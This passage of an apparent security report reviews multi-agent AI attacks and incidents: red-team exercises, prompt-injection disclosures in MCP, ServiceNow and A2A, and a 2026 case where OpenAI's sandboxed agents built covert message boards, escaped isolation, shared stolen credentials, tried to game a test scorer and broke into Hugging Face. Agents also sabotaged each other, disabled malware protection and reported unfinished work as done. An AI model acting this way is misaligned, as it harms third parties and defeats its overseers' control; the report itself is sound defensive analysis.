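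The third attack exploited cautious agents. The red team used three accounts to tell an agent about the same invented audit, and each account named the other two as able to confirm it. Many agents complied. One named five of its contacts and summarised its private conversations with them, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Others refused, one of them replying that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research does not report how many agents complied or refused.

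In the fourth attack, the red team asked another agent to collect information from the target under a friendly pretext, and never contacted the target directly. Over five messages, the target revealed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The intermediary agent passed all of this to the attacker.

The target could not trace the request to its source. The go-between had written its own message, longer and warmer than the attacker's, so neither the sender's name nor the wording pointed to the attacker. The go-between could identify who had asked but had no sign that the request was an attack, and its owner did not know about the exchange. Only a record of messages across the whole platform would show the connection. Even with that record, a search for the attacker's wording would miss the second request, so an investigator would need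 to know which message had prompted which. Liu and colleagues found that standard logs often lack this information.

According to Microsoft Research, testing agents in isolation cannot reproduce these attacks. That is clearly true of a self-copying message or a pile-on, but less clear for the medical details, because the post does not report how the target responds to a direct request for them. If the target would have given them to any stranger who asked, the go-between hid the attacker but did not cause the leak.

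### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller exercise in which the agents had far more freedom. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents built with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, messaging and tools. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, shared chat channels on Discord and their own virtual machines. There were no restrictions on which tools they used, and they could rewrite their own operating instructions.

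The researchers describe eleven main cases. In one, an agent asked to protect a stranger's secret disabled its own email set-up and reported that the secret had been deleted, although the message was still on the mail provider's server. In another, the same agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine. In a third, it kept apologising for a real privacy mistake until it agreed to leave the server. About ten large attachments were enough to disable a mail server. In one case that went well, an agent taught another to download research papers, and the two worked out together why the first instructions had failed.

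Small changes in a request often decided whether an agent complied.

| Aim of the request | The agent refused | The agent complied |
|---|---|---|
| Pose as its owner | In a shared channel, where it checked the account's identity | In a new private channel, where it relied on the display name |
| Obtain a social security number | When asked for the number | When asked for the email containing it |
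| Misuse the owner's mail | When asked to alter stored messages | When asked to list messages and reveal their contents |

In the case in the first row, the agent had already marked the impostor as suspicious, but that warning did not carry over to the private channel. There, the agent deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the impostor administrative access.

Most of the cases show a person misleading one agent, so the exercise contains less evidence about communication between agents than its size suggests. In the clearest example, an agent wrote a set of rules with a researcher who was not its owner. The agent kept a link to the rules in its memory, and the researcher could still edit them. Later edits led the agent to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the chat server. The agent also sent the link to a second agent without being asked. Shapira and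 colleagues treat this as extending the attacker's control, although they describe no harmful act by the second agent.

In another case, a researcher told two agents to keep responding to each other, and they did so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly what CORTEX uses for two or three alerts. More worryingly, the agents also started background jobs with no end date and reported the work as finished.

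An earlier loop alarmed an owner into shutting one agent down, but it later emerged that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. People started most of the agents' activity throughout the exercise, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents on Microsoft's platform acted on their own much more, so that exercise is the better guide to what agents do to one another unprompted.

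In five further cases, the attacks failed. The agents refused to forge an email's sender, tamper with stored mail or publish a hostile broadcast aimed at other agents. One also turned down more than 14 requests that used false signs of authority to seek restricted technical content. The researchers warn against reading too much into these refusals. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

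Boran (2026), in *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, objects to alarmed coverage of the study and asks for more attention to guardrails. She is right that few of the cases look like rebellion, but the agents mostly followed instructions too readily, including instructions from people with no authority to give them.

### Agents that warn one another

A few agents on Microsoft's platform became more careful without anyone telling them to. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its owner's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed the manifesto's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research says the share of such agents was small but gives no figure. It also reports no attack success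 rates from before and after the manifesto, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Shapira and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. A researcher separately asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When both posted summaries of their day in a shared channel, the first warned the second that the requests looked like social engineering, an attempt to manipulate it into giving access. The second had already moved the file, but it agreed to stop complying, which might have prevented the next request from succeeding.

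Attackers can exploit the same habit of passing on warnings. The false accusation in Microsoft's test was a security warning, and it spread through the same forum and votes as the manifesto. The two agents' exchange also inspired Shapira and colleagues to run another test, in which a researcher posed as an agent's owner and reported an invented emergency involving a named person. Within minutes, the agent emailed the accusation to its full mailing list and beyond. Requiring proof before agents pass on a warning would reduce the spread of false ones but slow the network's reaction to a real attack.

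Agreement between agents can also be weaker evidence than it looks. A researcher emailed two agents claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim and congratulated each other on catching it. But they had checked it by asking whoever was using the supposedly stolen account. They happened to be right, but if the account really had been stolen, the thief could have given the same answer. This mistake would be serious in a SOC, where agents routinely investigate stolen accounts.

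### Irregular's simulated company

Agents can also defeat security controls when nobody has planted hostile text. In March 2026, Irregular, a security firm that has tested models for AI developers, published *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a report on agents that did office jobs in a fictional company's simulated network. The agents ran on publicly available models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*.

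The results differed by job:

- A group of research agents obtained a document that its account had no permission to read.
- An agent in charge of a backup server switched off malware protection so that a download could finish.
- Two agents that drafted social media posts got a password past a filter meant to stop leaks.

Pressure between agents contributed to the first and third results. The lead research agent rejected its assistant's reports that access was forbidden. In the writing job, the reviewing agent at first refused to approve the post, but the other agent persuaded it that management had the right to decide.

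Nobody told the agents to use hacking methods, as Irregular stresses, but in two of the three jobs a malicious user had asked for the harmful result. In one, the file to be downloaded was malware, and in the other, the user wanted the password in the post. Only the research job began with an innocent request.

The prompts may also have encouraged the behaviour. The lead research agent's prompt included "Do not take no for an answer!", and the backup agent's prompt included an instruction not to accept errors for any reason. The simulated network contained weaknesses for the agents to find, and Irregular itself compares some security messages to bait. Irregular defends the setup by arguing that developers commonly use such wording to make agents finish more tasks, and that giving agents broad access to commands is also standard practice. None of the prompts mentioned security, but Irregular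 adds that an instruction to be "creative but not malicious" would not be a reliable fix.

This is a reasonable case that a company could build such agents by accident, but it does not show how often they would misbehave. Irregular gives no rates, though it says the backup agent was likely to refuse and the reviewing agent stopped in most runs. Without rates for the same jobs under milder instructions, readers can't tell how much the prompts mattered.

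A similar dispute followed tests of AI agents' cyber skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in August 2026. Some agents attacked real targets outside the test. Willison called this "entirely unsurprising", because the testers had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters. Scientific American reports that some prompts were also misconfigured. It also reports that in some runs agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. The permissive set-up therefore explains some of the behaviour, but probably not all.

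### Longer runs with newer models

Conflicting instructions can set agents against one another without any attacker. In a test described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same program into a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Over four hours, with every model tested, agents came to treat the others as deliberate obstacles and sabotaged their work, for instance by disabling their accounts.

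Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, so it can report rates, unlike the red-team exercises. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one side winning by force or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs without being told to, though some truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. A SOC could create the same conflict by telling one agent to isolate a server and another to keep it running.

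Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were held by individual agents. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An agent that holds a decisive log entry may therefore fail to mention it or fail to convince the others.

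Both tests put copies of one model together. Emergence AI mixed different models in a long simulation of a society. According to Verdict, the Claude agents followed the rules when they were among themselves but resorted to intimidation and theft in a world they shared with other models. A simulated society differs greatly from alert triage, but the result is a reason to test a SOC's agent together with the vendors' agents it will work with.

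### Ordinary use, and use in a SOC

A determined search finds rare faults as well as common ones. Suppose that 20 researchers each make ten attempts a day for 14 days. A weakness that works once in a thousand attempts would have a 94 per cent chance of turning up at least once, and in a list of cases it would look much the same as one that works every time. Shapira and colleagues say that they did not set out to estimate failure rates, and they did not record every failed attempt. A patient attacker could also find the rare fault, but its presence in the list is weak evidence of how often it would occur in an ordinary week.

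*When Agents Talk* (2026) observes agents in public use rather than in a red-team exercise. It classifies 18.28 per cent of 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Some of these posts tried to collect passwords or gave other agents commands to run. The percentage does not show how many agents acted on what they read.

None of the exercises took place in a SOC, where the controls could block some of these attacks. In a system with fixed stages, like CORTEX, an agent cannot pick a new recipient, so Microsoft's self-copying message could not spread. A context that lasts for only one alert would also have dropped the link to the outsider's rules. The go-between attack would be harder to stop, because SOC agents routinely ask one another about users and devices, and a request reworded by an approved agent would look like any other.

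## Flaws reported in shipped agent products and protocols

Red teams mostly attack systems that they or their employers control, whereas vulnerability disclosures concern software that other organisations already use. Typically, a researcher reports a weakness privately to the maker, the maker decides whether to change anything, and the researcher then publishes the details. Disclosures therefore often include the maker's own view of whether the behaviour was a mistake, which experiments lack. Many disclosed flaws also receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue.

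Four disclosures from November 2025 to October 2026 bear on how agents reach tools, data and one another.

### Unchecked addresses in MCP servers

From May to October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported flaws in MCP servers, the programs that carry out agents' tool calls. His reports mainly concern server-side request forgery, in which an attacker supplies an address and the server fetches it without checking where it leads. The attacker can then use the server to reach internal systems closed to outsiders, including cloud services that issue access credentials.

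In ordinary web software, the attacker normally sends the address to the server. With MCP, the address comes from a language model, so an attacker may only need to get hostile text in front of that model. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, describes this problem. It says that an MCP server treats each request as coming from authorised software with vetted inputs, which is often untrue. In a SOC, a triage agent that looks up suspicious links would routinely pass addresses to its tools, many of them chosen by attackers.

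The draft was a working document due to expire on 3 December 2026. Mohiuddin tested his scanning tool only on servers built to contain the flaws, and left tests on working systems for later research.

Later reports concern real servers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, lists five organisations that have each fixed this type of flaw: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

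The case with the best public record is Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. The toolbox cleaned its input but followed redirects without checking the final destination, according to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google's fix checks where a request is going and lets operators list allowed and blocked address ranges. Another request-forgery flaw in the toolbox, published four days earlier, could leak a user's access token or a service account's more powerful token, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026).

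Google rated CVE-2026-14540 at 8.0 out of 10, a score that takes into account the absence of any reported exploit. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the US government's page on the flaw, had no score of its own. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14540* gives 6.1 on an older version of the scale and a 0.1 per cent predicted chance of exploitation. That low prediction is compatible with the ratings, which measure how much damage the flaw could do if someone used it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation, but it made that entry on the day the record was published, so the entry does not cover the months since.

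JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only addresses on an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan introduced the flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers. Mohiuddin, who rates the flaw as medium severity, says the bank confirmed it and deployed a fix. Weaviate restricted one module to Google's own addresses. The server for France's open-data platform had fetched addresses supplied from outside.

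Google's published record credits Mohiuddin, so outsiders can check that case. For JPMorgan and Weaviate, Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's account of their responses. He also says five US federal servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings in October.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. He regards the fixes as confirmation. They show that unrelated teams make the same mistake, but not how many teams avoid it. A researcher would find about five cases by testing 100 servers if 5 per cent had the flaw, or by testing 14 if 37 per cent had it.

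Larger scans give a better idea of how common the flaw is. Security Horror's blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) reports that the security company BlueRock scanned over 7,000 publicly exposed MCP servers and found the flaw in 36.7 per cent of them. That would be more than 2,500 servers. The scan left out servers inside company networks, where a SOC would probably run its own. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports a separate count of 253 verified flaws in 118 servers, or just over two per affected server.

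### Whether "protocol pivoting" is new

Mohiuddin also argues that attackers can combine weaknesses in different agent protocols. In his May 2026 preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*, he describes what he calls a new attack class, in which an attacker enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols and gains abilities that only another protocol provides.

For example, a hostile log entry might mislead a triage agent that uses MCP for its tools and A2A for delegation. The agent could then obtain internal data through an MCP tool and pass a task to a vendor's agent, which accepts it on the triage agent's authority. The preprint also covers the reverse, in which an impostor on A2A influences what an agent does through MCP. It mainly argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone, so defences within one protocol miss attacks that move between the two.

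Other security researchers consider the underlying flaws familiar. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* places request forgery in MCP servers among "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". Security Horror complains that web engineers have been checking for request forgery since 2017 and that MCP developers seem to have learned nothing from them. Neither mentions protocol pivoting by name, but if both the flaws and the prompt injection used to trigger them are already well known, only the combination could be new.

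Even the combination has precedents. In March 2026, two months before the preprint, *AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) described agents as a new form of lateral movement, the security term for an intruder's progress from one system to others. An agent can use its existing authority to connect previously isolated systems, so the intruder doesn't need a new network path or stolen credentials. Schneider agrees with Mohiuddin that something has changed, but says the change is in the agents themselves.

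*Breaking the Control Plane*, a talk at the TROOPERS conference, takes a position between the two sides. It argues that classic flaws do much more harm in agent systems because MCP servers often run with production credentials, while the companies that deploy them treat them as developer tools and rarely analyse the threats to them. One example is a server for Atlassian's workplace software that has been downloaded over four million times.

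Mohiuddin was also more cautious in his June draft than in his preprint. He called pivoting a "pattern", acknowledged earlier work on similar movement within MCP, and left the subject for further analysis.

The five fixes don't settle whether pivoting is a new class of risk, because each owner corrected a server without having to change A2A. A control of the kind Yang and colleagues recommend would provide better evidence. Researchers could run the same attack on a system that uses only MCP and on one that uses both protocols, then see whether adding A2A lets the attack go further. On present evidence, pivoting is a useful description of a plausible risk, but the claim that it is a new class is weak.

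Whoever maintains the server is responsible for addressing request forgery, but it is not obvious who should address movement between protocols, especially in a SOC that buys its agents from several vendors.

### ServiceNow agents that enlist one another

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can read and update the records. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that hostile text in a ticket could make a harmless agent enlist a more powerful one.

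Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, tested this with two standard agents, one that categorised tickets and one that managed records. He planted the text in a ticket, using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. When an administrator later asked for help with that ticket, the agents copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's, where he could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data outside the organisation.

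The attack relied on three defaults. The standard models supported agent discovery, which lets one agent find another to help with a task. The platform automatically put agents deployed to the same channel into one team, and it marked agents as discoverable when someone published them. A customer could therefore link two agents unintentionally, which is the weakness in the earlier example of the ticket, endpoint and mail agents.

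By default, the agents run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, which is the standard fix for the confused deputy problem. The fix failed here because the administrator started the conversation but someone else had written the text. Limiting the agents to the privileges of the text's author, as David C advises, would have blocked the copying, but also much of the agents' normal work.

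ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello also described it as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025). Customers can put agents into separate teams and require a person to supervise powerful tools. AppOmni says these attacks succeed only when tools run without supervision.

Both agents in the main test were ServiceNow's own and would have passed identity checks; only the ticket was hostile. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* misdescribes the finding when it refers to malicious low-privileged agents that recruit others.

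AppOmni describes successful tests but gives no success rate and reports no use by attackers. On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) launched a product to detect and block such attacks on ServiceNow agents. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of its assessment of the danger, though ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour itself in its reply.

Antipov (2026), in *«Агент против агента»* ("Agent against agent"), reports that one AI bot deceived another and almost compromised the code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. Antipov describes this as the first attack in which one agent recruits another, but AppOmni had demonstrated such recruitment nine months earlier.

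### A hostile agent in an A2A session

Both of ServiceNow's agents belonged to the organisation that ran them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied what a hostile outside agent could do. It built two demonstrations in which a financial assistant asked a remote research assistant for market news over A2A. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reported the work in early November.

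The financial assistant trusted whatever the research assistant sent. In one demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless questions before it delivered the news. In response, the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, extra requests from the research assistant led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for.

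The user would probably have noticed neither. The questions and answers were visible only because Unit 42 used a developer interface that shows every step. In an ordinary chat window, the user would have seen a request for news followed by a news summary.

Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling. It says the technique exposes no vulnerability in A2A, and it had not seen attackers use it. The demonstrations show that the attack can work, but Unit 42 does not report the number of attempts. For the share purchase, it assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had.

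Unit 42 argues that the attack suits A2A better than MCP, because A2A agents can remember a conversation and adapt to it, while MCP servers usually handle each request separately and contain no model. This is a fair description of simple tool servers, but the distinction is weaker in systems such as CORTEX, where agents also use MCP to reach other agents. A remote model could send misleading follow-up questions over either protocol.

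A SOC that sends a suspicious file to a vendor's agent would have a similar problem. The vendor's agent could reasonably ask who opened the file, what else was running on the device and whether other machines had a copy. A hostile agent could ask the same questions to learn how much the defenders knew. Proof of identity would keep out an impostor, but Unit 42 acknowledges that it doesn't help if someone has taken over the genuine agent. Unit 42 says the risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, so a SOC's exchanges with outside vendors deserve more attention than messages between its own agents.

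### One permission across a Google project

In July 2026, the security firm Varonis reported a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots. Varonis named the flaw Rogue Agent and said that permission to edit one chatbot could be enough to take control of others.

Developers can add their own code to agents on Google's Dialogflow CX platform. According to PointGuard AI's *One Permission Turns Google Dialogflow CX Into a Rogue Agent*, the platform by default ran all the agents in a project in one shared environment. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) adds that this environment had excessive privileges and allowed code to overwrite important files. As a result, anyone who could edit one agent could interfere with the others in the project.

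An attacker with that permission could have read live conversations, stolen credentials and made a company's chatbots ask customers to re-enter their passwords. The reports differ on how many agents were exposed. SC Media and PointGuard AI refer to all the agents in a project, but The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) says that only agents with custom code enabled were at risk. It also says that an outsider with no access could not have carried out the attack.

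Google released a first fix in April and completed the repair by June. It said it knew of no customer whose agents attackers had compromised, but SC Media reports that the attack was nearly undetectable in Google's cloud logs, so compromises could have gone unnoticed. Researchers advised customers to search the audit logs and also inspect their agents' custom code by hand.

The attack is a risk of combined access, although it required neither prompt injection nor messages between the agents. A reviewer who let a contractor edit one minor chatbot might unknowingly have given the contractor a way into a more sensitive one. Google corrected an earlier flaw in the same platform in February 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes how permission to edit one agent's connections to outside services could also extend beyond that agent and give access to resources across the project.

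### Coding errors, default settings and design choices

The kind of fault largely determined what the maker did about it.

| Disclosure | Kind of fault | Response | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request forgery in MCP servers | Coding error | Five organisations fixed their servers; findings on five US federal servers remained open | None recorded for Google's flaw on 31 July 2026 |
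| ServiceNow Now Assist | Default settings | ServiceNow clarified its documentation | AppOmni reports none |
| Hostile agent over A2A | Design choice | No protocol flaw to patch | Unit 42 had seen none |
| Google Dialogflow CX | Design choice, also the default | Google changed the platform | Google knew of none |

Coding errors are the easiest flaws to fix, because the maker can add the missing check and customers can install the new version. When the fault is a default setting, customers have to know the setting exists and change it themselves. AppOmni found that users often did not realise the platform had grouped their agents into a team. ServiceNow's customers can now read about this behaviour, but the defaults stay the same unless they change them.

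Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw or a design choice depends partly on the maker. Google treated Dialogflow's shared environment as a flaw and repaired it. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) covers a report by the security company Ox that the way MCP runs commands could let attackers take over as many as 200,000 servers. Anthropic, which developed the protocol, called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the architecture. Ox argued that one change to the protocol would have reduced the risk in many products at once. A protocol's designers may have good reasons to leave such controls to developers, but every developer then has to implement them correctly, and Mohiuddin's reports show that even large organisations sometimes fail to do so.

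SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an assessment by Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, of the July revision of MCP. The revision removed several old risks and made stronger authentication mandatory. But it let the agent's software hold information that a server once kept, so developers must make sure nobody has altered it. Akamai also warns that a request's header may not match its contents. A gateway that checks only the tool's name in the header could then approve one action while the server carries out another.

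Makers rarely issue a CVE number for behaviour they consider intended, so a company that checks its agents against a list of known flaws would probably find the one in Google's toolbox but miss the ServiceNow defaults. Yet the defaults are more relevant to the risks of agent communication, because they determine which agents can contact one another.

### How researchers choose their targets

These disclosures do not show how common each weakness is across agent products. Researchers look where they expect to find flaws, and they seldom name the products that passed. A flaw at Google or JPMorgan also attracts more attention than the same flaw at an unknown firm, so the presence of well-known names does not show that large organisations do worse than small ones.

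Access also affects which products researchers test. Anyone can read JPMorgan's open-source code or build an agent on Dialogflow, but few outsiders can test a product sold only to large companies. Vendors who publish their code and credit the people who find flaws may therefore look less secure than vendors who do neither.

The researchers' business interests affect which risks they study and how they describe them. AppOmni and Palo Alto Networks promote their own products in their reports on the attacks, and Mohiuddin develops a free scanner for the flaws he reports. The findings may still be correct. Google's fixes and ServiceNow's reply are good evidence that two of the weaknesses were real, but much weaker evidence of how likely an attack is.

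For a SOC, the most important gap in the public record is the systems that security teams build for themselves. Outside researchers cannot obtain an in-house triage system, and the team that runs it has little reason to publish its flaws. Such a system may contain an MCP server with the same unchecked addresses, or agents that can enlist one another by default, without these flaws ever being made public.

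## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, not defending a company's network, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The incident matters here because the agents organised the break-in through a channel that nobody had approved and few people at OpenAI knew about.

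Most of the evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's own. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### The tests and the shared repository

The main test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI says in its technical report that it runs the test without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most a model can do. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with the filters on. The other was an unreleased research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR estimates that the research model ran about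 95 per cent of the agents involved.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to contact one another or the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package repository, a store of ready-made programs hosted on Artifactory. Many of the sandboxes used the same credentials for the repository, and an agent in one of them could leave something there for an agent in another to find.

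Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that were stuck on a task but had a large budget left kept looking for another way to pass. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On average, agents discussed an unsolved task more than 40 times as often as one of the others.

### From a note to a break-in

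OpenAI's technical report gives these dates, in universal time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in the repository, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the repository. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the repository |
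| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents using the repository as a message board, but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocks the repository out. OpenAI opens a security incident and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt repository |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
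| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

The first note read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found it and similar notes, and began leaving their own requests and answers. Four days before that note, a single agent had tried to reach the internet through the repository and failed. The agents that succeeded on 26 May relied partly on information from the board.

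At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, obtained credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

The alert of 19 July came from an attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems, separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and the next day OpenAI had contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not find Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files until 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in.

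### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated, used the board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. The board grew quickly, with 53 agents posting 1,188 messages in its first three hours.

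The investigators checked how complete their evidence was by tracing messages to the agents that wrote them. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, and most of the messages they tried to trace came from agents outside that set. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for use of the board. With this set, they traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact action that created them and another six to a likely author.

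The figure of 70,000 is reliable because it counts text that still exists, but the figure of 700 depends on a model's judgement of which agents took part. The findings about motives are even less certain. Three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR found that the model made errors and adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

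OpenAI also defined what the investigators could cover. Nearly all their evidence dates from 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

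As a result, METR provides independent evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but OpenAI's own account is the only source for what its staff knew and when.

### A permitted service as an unreviewed channel

The incident most clearly shows how agents can bypass security review. OpenAI had approved the repository only for installing software. For the first message board, the agents used credentials OpenAI had given them, so they did not need to break in.

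When OpenAI rebuilt the repository in July, it withdrew the shared credentials from new research work and blocked the route to administrator access. The rebuild also happened to wipe the board. The agents then began putting messages in folder names. This again required only the access they needed to install software. One agent set up what became the main board without knowing that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. METR found that agents had several other ways to communicate through the repository, and some outside it. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

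A review that covered only whether the agents could install packages safely would have missed all of this. Reviewers also needed to check whether one agent could write anything, even a folder name, that another could read. The same check applies to the caches, case notes and ticket systems that agents in a SOC share.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day as the technical report, the channels often began when an agent left a note for itself as a form of memory. Another agent would find the note, conclude that it was not alone and reply.

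The agents used the board to create their own substitute for a review. They named owners for shared work, asked others to hold off, and announced plans that any agent could veto. This sometimes restrained them. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, got none, and went ahead. No human took part in either decision.

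### Credentials that passed from one test to the next

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board, though METR's account mentions only two. The next day, agents also posted credentials from Hugging Face's production systems. An agent in a separate test later used one of these, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

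OpenAI had given each agent a task that required no information from the others, so by the strict measure of over-exposure, every credential on the board was excessive. The usual remedy is to filter what an agent sends to a known recipient, but here any agent could read the board, including agents that had not yet started when a credential was posted.

On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. To end the exposure, OpenAI would therefore have had to find and delete whatever the agents had left behind, as well as end the test.

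Together, the agents had far more access than any one of them had alone. One had found a way to reach the internet, another had credentials, and a third had a method for using them. OpenAI warns defenders elsewhere to expect attackers' agents to combine their discoveries in the same way.

### How one finding redirected hundreds of agents

Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials discovered a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal its files. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it. A third called the result more important than its own project and created a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of agents left what they were doing within hours, and participation in the attack rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to more than 90 per cent.

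Many agents had been trying to deceive the test's automated scorer and turned to Hugging Face's systems to find out how it worked. OpenAI (2026) first gave a different explanation, writing in its disclosure of 21 July that the models had gone after the test's solutions. METR's analysis suggests that both aims were present, but that the main aim was to learn about the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents it examined and to find solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent.

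Part of this effort was based on a shared mistake. The agents had read in the test's published paper that a correct answer would count only if they reached it in the intended way, and they repeated this to one another on the board. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they reached their answers. Most of the agents already had correct answers, so they gained nothing from days of hacking.

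How far agents were following orders is less clear. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But METR also had a model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An assignment or a division of labour was among the reasons of only 25, while an interest in the scorer was among the reasons of 97. METR did not check these classifications in detail. They suggest that more agents joined because they heard of a promising opportunity than because they were instructed to, which would fit Vaid's finding that agents copy a method they have seen succeed.

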